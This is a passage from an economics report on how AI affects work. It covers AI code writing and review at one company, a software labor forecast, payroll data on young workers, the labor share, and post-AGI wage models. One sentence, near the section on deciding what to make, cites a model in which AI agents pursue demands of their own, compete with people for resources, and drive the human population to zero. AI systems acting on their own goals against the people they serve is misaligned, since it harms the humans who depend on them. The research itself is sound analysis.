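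This σ describes how well extra code makes up for a shortage of later human work, not how well AI replaces a person who writes code, so it cannot go straight into the η-versus-σ test. The limit is also looser for newer tools. Agents raised the number of pull requests by far more than the model predicts, probably because they do part of the later work too.

The second obstacle was that more releases did not appear to lead to more use. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps collected in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Google's and Chrome's stores also had more new releases without more downloads. Demirer, Musolff and Yang cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or users never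 found them. Their data also exclude software that companies buy or build for their own use, which many programmers work on.

#### Review at a company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. In their more cautious estimate, which removes effects shared by all developers in the same month, the researchers attribute a 46 percent increase to AI.

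The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that someone later reverted, or undid, did not rise. But the company had to review far more code. The next table combines the growth in total changes with the share that people or AI reviewed.

| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
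|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, but the number of human-reviewed changes more than doubled. There were only about 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled roughly twice the load. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The company therefore needed more oversight in total but less per change, and it used AI for much of that oversight.

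Reverts stayed flat, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that quality held up, because hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code can take longer to cause trouble. The company was also an unusually favorable setting for AI, with no spending limits and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound.

Other evidence suggests that human review gets thinner as AI does more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did, although the gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that only 1 percent had never used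 AI in review. Between 13 and 23 percent let it generate review comments on its own.

### A two-year forecast for software development

The forecast starts with $100 of spending on software: $5 for AI, $45 for people who write code, and $50 for people who specify, review, test and release it. The $5 is based on the company that He and colleagues studied, where spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, AI's share of the combined cost of developer and tool rose from 0.3 to 5.4 percent. The split between the $45 and the $50 is an assumption.

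Four other inputs are needed:

- The price of a given amount of AI work falls by 90 percent over the two years. The recent fall was nearly that large in a single year, but firms keep moving to more expensive models.
- σ between AI and people who write code is 1.5, within the earlier range of 0.8 to 2.5 for standardized digital work.
- Human oversight per unit of finished software falls by 20 percent, slightly less than the fall in the share of changes that people reviewed at the company. This input includes any oversight tasks that AI takes over.
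- η is 1. No study cited here measures it for software.

The calculation assumes that wages stay constant, that competition passes all savings on to customers, and that finished software needs code and oversight in fixed proportions. Using a σ of 0.25 between code and oversight, as in the GitHub study, would change the result by less than half a percentage point.

1. AI is 10 percent of the cost of writing code ($5 of $50). The exact cost formula used for large price changes gives a new cost c of 0.676, a fall of 32 percent. Human writing time per unit falls to c^σ, or 0.556 of its old level.
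2. Finished software costs 0.5 × 0.676 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.738 of what it did before, a fall of 26 percent.
3. With η at 1, customers buy 1 ÷ 0.738 = 1.355 times as much, a rise of about 35 percent.
4. Writing hours change to 0.556 × 1.355 = 0.753 of their old level, a fall of 25 percent. Oversight hours change to 0.8 × 1.355 = 1.084, a rise of 8 percent.
5. Total human hours fall by 7 percent, assuming the same hourly pay for both kinds of work.

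Customers spend the same $100, but about $12 now goes to AI instead of $5. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range tested | Change in total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | −20% to +26% |
| σ in writing code | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.5 | +2% to −22% |
| Oversight per unit | −20% | −50% to +20% | −10% to −5% |
| AI's share of cost | 5% | 2% to 10% | −4% to −7% |
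| Code-writing's share of cost, including AI | 50% | 35% to 65% | −5% to −9% |

η moves the answer most, and it is the input with the least evidence behind it. App downloads are a poor guide, because many apps are free and a lower cost of production can't make them cheaper. A better measure would be how many more projects businesses commission when quotes for custom software fall.

The effects of the inputs also depend on one another. If η is 0.5, total hours fall by 8 to 31 percent across the range for oversight, because customers use little of the saving to buy more software. If η is 2, total hours rise by 25 percent when σ is 0.8 and by 31 percent when σ is 2.5. In that case, making people who write code easier to replace creates jobs overall, because software becomes cheaper and every additional sale needs oversight.

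#### What the forecast means for bargaining power

Junior programmers who mainly write code have the weakest prospects. There are fewer hours of that work, and an employer that loses a junior programmer can use AI instead, which raises what the employer could earn without an agreement (f in the Nash formula). Reviewers' hours grow slightly in the central case, but AI already reviews 84 percent of changes at the company in the study, so the extra work may not raise reviewers' pay much.

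People who understand old systems may do better. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022, but by about 12 percent in older projects, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the difference. Still, an engineer who maintains a program from 2012 is probably harder to replace with AI than one who writes a new website.

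In the central case, AI suppliers more than double their revenue from software development, though they may have to pay much of it to the owners of scarce chips and memory. Customers get about 35 percent more software for the same money.

### What has happened to young workers

The forecast for software is a small fall in total work and a larger fall in execution. If juniors do more of the execution than experienced workers do, hiring of juniors should fall while employment of experienced workers holds up. US payroll data show that pattern across many occupations, but economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

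In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model can affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had also grown by 10 percent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

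An earlier version of the study reported a 16 percent relative fall, but that figure is not directly comparable because it came from a regression that removed firm-wide shocks. The simpler measure gave 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap has since widened by about 4 points. Employment rose about 10 percent among workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two fifths of occupations, and overall employment in exposed occupations did not collapse.

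Employers hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them. Gan describes similar evidence from Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who used résumé data on about 65 million US workers and identified firms that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at those firms had fallen by about 9 percent relative to other firms, also through slower hiring. Senior employment showed no break. This design covers firms that were trying to use AI, not just occupations where AI might be useful. However, firms that seek such staff may also differ from others in their hiring plans.

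Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to distinguish uses that automate work from uses that help a person do it. Young workers' employment fell most where automation was common. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth, and the association weakened with age. This pattern fits a forecast in which AI replaces execution but substitutes less well for experience.

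However, the result hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded. The lower cost of writing code cannot explain why employers are hiring fewer young receptionists. Either AI is affecting execution in many kinds of office work, or something else is reducing the hiring of young workers in the same occupations.

#### The remote-work objection

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work is a better explanation. Juniors who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so employers have less reason to hire them. The occupations most suited to remote work are also among the most exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A study that includes only AI exposure may therefore count effects of remote work as effects of AI.

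The data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken alone, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires when an occupation moves from one standard deviation below average exposure to one above. When both are in the same regression, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also shifted hiring away from juniors afterward.

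Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same control to the ADP data. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They attribute the disagreement to Lambert and Schindler's use of online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

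The tellers and receptionists are the best evidence against a purely remote-work explanation. But controlling for the share of college graduates in an occupation cuts the gap from 18 to 9 points. That could mean AI replaces what people learn in college, or that the market for graduates weakened for another reason. The gap also peaked in 2020, during the pandemic, and began to close long before ChatGPT. By late 2022, however, it had returned to its 2018–2019 level, and it kept falling after that.

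The size of the national effect is less certain than the payroll figures suggest. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points by 2024 and not statistically significant, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP payroll data. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the US economy.

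#### Why the total effect is close to zero

The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear relation between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). It also found that the mix of jobs people held was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this difference began before AI use became widespread.

This is consistent with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of its sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent shortfall, the missing jobs would be at most about 1 percent of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national data. Lambert and Schindler also cite a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked Danish workers' reported AI use to government records and found little effect on earnings or hours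 two years after ChatGPT's release.

Recent figures on job advertisements fluctuate too much to settle the matter. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 40 percent in July 2026 to 29 percent in September, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). Brookings adds that measures of exposure give different results, and that the most exposed occupations can change as AI improves. A forecaster should repeat the comparison with several measures before treating a small change as a trend.

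#### Pay has moved less than employment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between young workers in more and less exposed jobs. In exposed jobs, pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed at the same firm, while starting pay for older new hires grew slightly faster. Edlich and Slok found nearly the reverse, with slower wage growth in highly exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment.

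The payroll data leave out bonuses and company shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs. Employers also tend to avoid cutting the pay of current staff, so they may react first by hiring fewer people. Neither study yet shows a clear wage gain for the experienced workers who oversee AI, so if their bargaining power has grown, it has not had much effect on their base pay.

### What the falling labor share can tell us

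The US labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). Profit margins reached a record at the same time. The 52.8 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 58.4 percent cited earlier for 2019, which comes from a different statistical series.

AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the labor share had been falling for decades before generative AI existed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the fall to a decade of older automation, cost cutting and investment. AI could have contributed to the latest part of the decline, but the record low doesn't show how much.

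#### Investment that employs few people

AI can lower the labor share without replacing anyone at a firm that uses it. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on data centers is crowding out housing, factories and other investment. Data centers use a lot of capital and few workers. If $1 billion would create 1,000 permanent jobs in factories but only 100 in data centers, moving it from factories to data centers reduces demand for labor by 900 jobs. Krugman does not expect mass unemployment, because those workers can find other jobs, but he expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages.

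The argument depends on the two kinds of investment competing for the same money, workers or materials. If AI companies raise money that nobody would have put into housing or factories, the loss is smaller. Building data centers also creates jobs for a time, and Roytburg notes that it has supported construction and manufacturing while other sectors struggled. But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and buying imported servers does little for US factory workers. US net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

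Krugman's argument means that a falling national labor share is not enough to show that σ is above 1, because money can move from industries with a high labor share to industries with a low one while σ stays below 1 in all of them. A forecaster should first calculate how much of the fall happened within industries.

#### When wages rise as the share falls

Autor and Kausik are more optimistic because wages can rise while the labor share falls if output per hour grows fast enough. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. When there is more capital per worker, having machines do more of the work can raise wages.

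They estimate that the labor share was above this wage-maximizing level in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. For the US, a 1 percent fall in the labor share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, goes with a wage increase of about 2.4 percent, which requires output per hour to rise by about 3.4 percent. In the other eleven countries, the labor share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this held back wage growth by about 6 percent.

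The US data end in 2019, so they provide no direct evidence about generative AI. The latest figures also fit the theory poorly. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 1.7 percent and hours worked by 0.3 percent, but Daco describes real pay as flat or slightly lower. One quarter with high inflation is weak evidence, and average pay may catch up. But profit margins are at a record high, as one would expect if firms with market power were keeping the gains, a case that Autor and Kausik's theory does not cover.

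### Telling a low σ from slow adoption

In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between late 2022 and mid-2026, compared with 6 percent overall. This small difference could mean that AI is a poor substitute for people, that growing demand offset the jobs lost to AI, or that most firms have barely started to use AI. The next table lists observations that would help to distinguish a low σ from a high one if AI gets cheaper while its abilities stay the same.

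| What to observe | σ below 1 | σ well above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of cost at firms that have finished adopting it | Falls | Rises |
| Human hours per finished product after a further price cut | Barely change | Fall sharply |
| Hiring when a chip shortage makes AI more expensive | Barely changes per unit of output | Rises as people take work back |
| Human review time when output doubles | Nearly doubles | Grows little because AI takes over checks |

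Improvements in the models can make σ look too high. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI spending per developer grew about 20-fold, but the models improved and developers learned to use them during the same months.

Slow adoption can produce the opposite error. Suppose ten identical firms each use 10 units of AI and 100 hours of labor, and the price of AI halves. Two firms reorganize their work with a σ of 2.5, which multiplies their AI use per hour by 5.7. The other eight change nothing yet. If labor hours stay the same for now, AI use across the ten firms rises from 100 to 193 units. An economist looking only at the totals would calculate a σ of ln(1.93) ÷ ln(2), or about 0.95, and expect the labor share to hold steady, but it would fall as the other eight firms reorganized.

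The remedy is to follow firms from the date they adopt AI. In the 802-developer study, the increase in output was 51 percent after three months and 99 percent after nine, so a study that stopped at three months would have missed about half of the gain. The reason for the growth is uncertain. He and colleagues find that output rises with accumulated use, but they cannot separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the effect among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch rose sharply when a new model arrived, which suggests that better models caused most of the growth.

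If experience drives the gain, firms that adopt AI in 2027 will take months to change how much labor they need, whatever model they buy, but if better models drive it, many firms can change in the same quarter. Revelio Labs counted 17 percent fewer new adopters in September 2026 than in July, so some of the adjustment may still be years away. Until a study separates the effect of experience from that of better models, the small change in total employment is not a good reason to lower the software forecast's range for σ.

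## Extending the forecast to AI that can do all economically useful work

The software forecast assumed that after two years, each unit of finished software would still need four fifths as much human oversight as it did at the start. Every estimate of σ so far also comes from a period when some tasks needed people. As AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically useful work, even an accurate earlier estimate of σ can lead a forecaster to expect wages to rise when they are about to fall.

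*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how this can happen. In its model, production combines many small tasks. People can do all of them, but capital, which includes AI, can do only the automated ones. In those tasks, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. The table applies the paper's formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and a σ of 0.2 between tasks.

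| Share of tasks AI can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

σ is 0.2 in every row. An economist who measured it when AI could do half of all tasks would expect further automation to raise wages, and would be right until AI could do about 82 percent. The wage then falls by 85 percent, although 9 percent of tasks still need people.

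Workers earn more than capital as long as they are spread more thinly over the tasks only they can do than capital is over the automated ones. As AI takes over tasks, the same workers crowd into fewer of them. Once the crowding reaches a certain point, an additional worker is worth no more than an additional unit of capital, and some people go back to doing automated tasks alongside machines. People and capital are then perfect substitutes at the margin. This happens when the share of tasks AI can do reaches

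(K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)

where K/L is capital per worker. With ten units per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent. σ does not appear in the formula, so a long-range forecast has to track the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of capital per worker.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions about how tasks combine. In his model, people or compute can do each kind of work:

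amount of work done = L + Q/α

where L is the human work, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If AI cannot do the work at all, α is infinite.

Restrepo first assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work. AI could then do any work with enough compute, though using it might still be a waste. For physical work, Q includes the energy that machines need. For work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, he argues that enough compute can make up for what the AI lacks, so α is high but finite. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

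He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable if output is to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, and the work of academic economists.

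Restrepo proves that AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind of bottleneck work, it would hold back everything else as compute grew and the number of people stayed the same. The value of that work would keep rising, and eventually it would be worth assigning compute to it, however much it required. This is true even of the work people do best relative to AI, which the principle of comparative advantage might suggest leaving to people.

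#### How people and compute come to add up

Before AGI, people and compute each multiply what the other can do, so compute can be nearly useless without people. After AGI, their contributions add together instead, so compute is useful even without people.

1. AI does part of every kind of work, so a person who does one unit of work frees α units of compute.
2. The economy can use the freed compute for anything else. A person's work is therefore worth the same as α more units of compute.
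3. Adding up the available compute and the compute that people save gives a single total.
4. Doubling all inputs doubles output, so output is a constant, A, times that total.
5. People earn the most in the work where they save the most compute. Restrepo calls this amount their compute-equivalent units, or CEU.

The result is

output = A × (Q + CEU × number of workers)

with separate terms for workers with different skills. Supplementary work that AI leaves to people adds another term, but that term is smaller than the value of the compute it would take to replace them.

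Suppose each translation needs one hour of drafting and one hour of checking, and the translation company has ten hours of human work available. AI needs 1 unit of compute to replace an hour of drafting and 9 units to replace an hour of checking.

| Compute available | What AI can do | Translations | Hourly wage, in translations | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
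| 110 | Draft only | 10 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 110 | Draft and check | 20 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 1,010 | Draft and check | 110 | 0.9 | 8% |

In the second row, most of the compute sits idle because every translation needs an hour of human checking. In the last two rows, people spend all their working hours checking, and each hour saves 9 units of compute. A translation takes 10 units without human help, so A is 0.1 and an hour of human work is worth 0.9 translations. More compute no longer raises that wage.

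#### Wages stay above zero but lose their link to output

A worker's wage can't rise above the value of the compute that would replace them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If replacing a person takes 10^16 operations per second, an employer would need about five H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, no employer would pay more than about $10 an hour for that person's work. If it takes 10^18 operations per second, the limit is about $1,000 an hour.

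People who do supplementary work earn less than their ceiling. They keep this work because their wages are too low to justify using scarce compute on it. In this model, keeping a job through automation is therefore not a sign of strong bargaining power.

The labor share can't exceed human work's share of total work, measured in compute. That limit falls toward zero as compute grows, even if no worker takes a pay cut.

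Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy without any AI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as much as people did before AI, and earn more. The guarantee covers only total wages, so individual workers could still earn less. It can also fail if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or materials.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because it compares the economy after AGI with an economy that has no AI, not with today's economy. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage is 1.0 both before automation begins and after it is complete, which satisfies the guarantee. But workers who were earning 6.8 partway through automation lose 85 percent of their pay.

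#### Sudden and gradual transitions

Until AI can do all economically useful work, how a worker's pay changes depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, AI takes over a task only when that becomes a worthwhile use of compute, so wages move smoothly and people have time to change tasks. If compute is plentiful but AI lacks some abilities, the work of people with rare skills can become very valuable, then lose much of its value as soon as AI learns to do it.

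The second and third rows of the translation table show such a case: the wage falls from 1.0 to 0.9 when AI learns to check. If AI needed only 1 unit of compute to replace an hour of checking, the wage would drop to 0.5, its level before AI.

#### When AI also does the science

Restrepo extends the model to AI that does scientific work. Technology then improves at a rate of g ÷ β, where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. His output formula implies that production wages rise at the same rate. If compute grows by 40 percent a year and β is 4, wages grow by about 10 percent a year and output by about 50 percent. The labor share still tends to zero, but workers get steadily richer. AGI therefore does not necessarily stop wage growth, although it does in the simpler model.

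### How much compute it takes to halve labor's share

The upper limit on the labor share is

human compute ÷ (human compute + all other compute)

so it reaches 50 percent when the two amounts are equal. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. For eight billion people, that gives 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27. He puts the capacity of all computers at 10^21, so compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold.

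*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10^18 as the combined computing power of all human brains, but that is the high estimate for a single brain. A reader who used this figure would wrongly conclude that computers surpassed humanity's total computing power long ago.

Restrepo's figure of 10^21 is an estimate for early 2023 and is out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, by early 2026, chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20.2 million H100s. That is about 4 × 10^22 operations per second, or 40 times Restrepo's figure. Compute therefore has to grow only 2,000-fold to 200,000-fold from that level.

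The growth rate determines how long that takes. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The next table shows how long it would take if the total stock grew at that rate, or at a much slower 1.4-fold a year. It also includes 10^15 operations per second, which Restrepo uses as a low estimate in one of his calculations.

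| Compute to replace one person | Growth needed from 10^21 | Growth needed from 4 × 10^22 | Years at 2.5-fold a year | Years at 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 8,000-fold | 200-fold | 6 | 16 |
| 10^16 | 80,000-fold | 2,000-fold | 8 | 23 |
| 10^18 | 8 million-fold | 200,000-fold | 13 | 36 |

The limit applies only if AI can do all bottleneck work, and the labor share may fall below 50 percent earlier for other reasons, so these dates are not forecasts of when the labor share will collapse.

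A brain estimate is also only a stand-in for α, the compute AI needs to do a person's work, because AI does not have to imitate a brain. If better algorithms let AI do the same work with a tenth of the compute, the necessary growth falls tenfold. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that brings the date forward by two and a half years. A brain estimate ten times lower has the same effect.

Assuming everyone works around the clock makes the forecast date too late. If half the population works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, human compute is about a ninth as large and the date moves more than two years earlier.

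Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the estimate of 4 × 10^22 is based on chips' theoretical peak speed, includes chips that are not yet running, and leaves out smaller chip makers. The estimate also counts 8-bit operations, and counting the more precise 16-bit operations instead would roughly halve it. All of these problems matter less than the hundredfold gap between the brain estimates.

### Objections and replies

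#### Three economists on Restrepo's assumptions

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that AI can replace all work. People watch sport because human athletes struggle and succeed, and no amount of compute can supply that. But they add that labor's share of income may still fall, because AI needs to do only enough kinds of work for output to keep growing without the rest. If the value of an athlete's work has an upper limit and output does not, athletes keep their jobs while their share of income shrinks.

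Their doubts about scarce materials are harder to answer. Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and labor doubles output. If production also needs rare earth minerals that AI cannot replace, growth slows. The labor share would still fall, but the gain would be split between compute and the owners of those minerals. Korinek and Suh find that such a limit also hurts wages. In their simulation, where a fixed resource accounts for 10 percent of production, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, labor is no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks always need people.

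Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would be paid what they contribute. Very unequal wealth could give the owners of AI firms enough political power to change how the economy distributes income. Restrepo's wage formula describes a competitive market, so it does not cover that case.

Their last objection is that Restrepo simply assumes the supply of compute will grow. Ordinary microprocessors improved in performance by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips improved for longer but face the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, more compute means proportionally more spending.

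Despite the slowdown, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. But spending cannot rise at recent rates for long. If chips deliver 40 percent more computing per dollar each year, annual spending would have to rise by 79 percent a year to keep compute growing 2.5-fold annually, and would reach about 100 times its starting level after eight years. That is a good reason to take the slower column of the last table seriously, unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

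Algorithms may matter more than chips. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. Algorithms also have theoretical limits, but past progress in chips alone is a weak basis for predicting how fast α will fall.

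#### New kinds of work

David Autor expects new jobs to keep replacing those that machines take over. *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* summarizes research in which he and his co-authors traced the jobs that technological change has created over time. They found that technology creates work both by making people more useful and by enlarging the markets they serve. The article also cites a less encouraging study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that over the past 30 years machines displaced more labor than before and fewer new tasks appeared to make up for it.

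Autor's evidence is a good reason to expect new jobs in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since people could move into new jobs partly because machines could not do them. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, has to define a goal, draft a text, read the result and decide whether to try again. If AI can already do all of those things, it can do the new job as soon as it appears.

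This argument assumes that the list of basic human abilities is fixed, which nobody has shown. A forecaster can look for evidence in how quickly AI takes over new jobs. If prompt engineers, for example, still do most of their work themselves five years after the job appeared, new work gives people some protection. If AI takes over new jobs within months, a growing list of job titles is no reason to expect high wages.

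#### Services that people want from other people

Some buyers may prefer a human judge, priest or actor even if a machine performs better. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after AI can do everything. Restrepo rules this out by assuming, in his first premise, that compute can make up for the absence of a person.

Whether such services protect the labor share depends on how spending on them grows. Suppose people spend 10 percent of an income of 100 on human-made services, and income then rises to 1,000.

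| How buyers respond | Spending on human-made services | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| They keep spending 10 percent | 100 | 10% |
| They spend twice as much as before | 20 | 2% |
| They spend no more than before | 10 | 1% |

If buyers keep spending 10 percent, the people who provide these services share fully in growth, and the labor share never falls below 10 percent. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, which shows demand for those services but doesn't show that buyers want a person to provide them. Data on what patients or students pay for a human provider when an equally good AI is available would be more useful.

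Preferences can also change. Korinek and Suh point out that people may find it hard to defend human judges if AI judges are clearly less biased. Robots may become hard to tell apart from people. A forecaster should therefore assume a range for the share of spending rather than treat today's preferences as permanent.

#### Deciding what to make

*If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* argues that somebody still has to specify what the economy should produce. AI could make any meal or film, but entrepreneurs and customers would draw on their own tastes and experience to decide which ones they want. On this view, making such choices is labor that AI won't replace as long as production serves human wishes.

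The article looks for signs of such demand by scoring US occupations on how much they involve directing and deciding, after removing the effect of general mental difficulty. Occupations with management traits added 20 million jobs over two decades, while other occupations added 5 million. In occupations more exposed to AI, directing and deciding were also associated with higher wages. The confidence interval for this association is 0.11 to 0.52 when all years are combined, but it extends just below zero in single years.

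The article calls these results illustrative. They are consistent with managers gaining from AI, but also with a general rise in managers' pay and numbers. Much of the period came before generative AI, and the exposure score measures how far AI could apply to a job, not how much anyone used it.

Even if people always make the final choices about what AI produces, few may earn a living that way. Someone who orders dinner specifies a product but pays for it instead of receiving a wage. At work, one person can direct thousands of AI systems, just as a few people can make the research decisions at an AI company. Checking AI output may also employ few people, even if human checking is scarce.

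It also depends on people being the buyers. In an earlier model, described in the same article, Korinek lets AI agents have demands of their own. People then have to compete with them for resources, and without strong protections such as property rights, the human population falls to zero.

### Wages that rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh simulate four ways in which automation could proceed.

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages |
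|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Their share falls by 1% a year | Grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If AI eventually does every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. If some tasks always remain for people, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, while new capital makes people scarcer relative to machines. In the simulations, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so labor stops being scarce once AI can do 82 percent of tasks. If capital grew tenfold before then, the threshold would rise to 98 percent.

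The deciding condition compares two rates. Let a be the rate at which AI takes over the remaining human tasks and k the rate at which capital can grow in the long run. With σ between tasks at 0.5, the results are:

- If a is less than half of k, wages grow at 2 × a, so faster automation raises them.
- If a is between half of k and k, wages grow at 2 × (k − a), so faster automation slows them down.
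- If a is greater than k, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there.

Korinek and Suh's settings put k at 18 percent a year. Wages then grow by 2 percent a year if a is 1 percent, by 18 percent if a is 9 percent, and by 6 percent if a is 15 percent. In that last case, output grows by 18 percent, so the labor share tends to zero even while wages rise. (The paper gives its limit as one, which its own growth rates contradict.)

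A k of 18 percent is far above the growth rate of any large economy today. If capital could grow by only 5 percent a year, wages would collapse once AI took over more than 5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. So wages can fall even if full automation never arrives, as Korinek also stresses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

Governments could try to slow automation down. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wants the fastest wage growth starts slowing automation after year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. A country that slowed automation on its own would also have to compete with countries that did not.

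Compute owners' gains may fade in these models too. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks, compute is scarce and earns very high returns. As investors add more of it, those returns fall to the level of other capital, as happened with earlier shortages. Most income still goes to capital as a whole, but makers of scarce chips probably won't keep today's margins for thirty years.

### When AI might match professionals

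The best recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May. Respondents made forecasts about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100.

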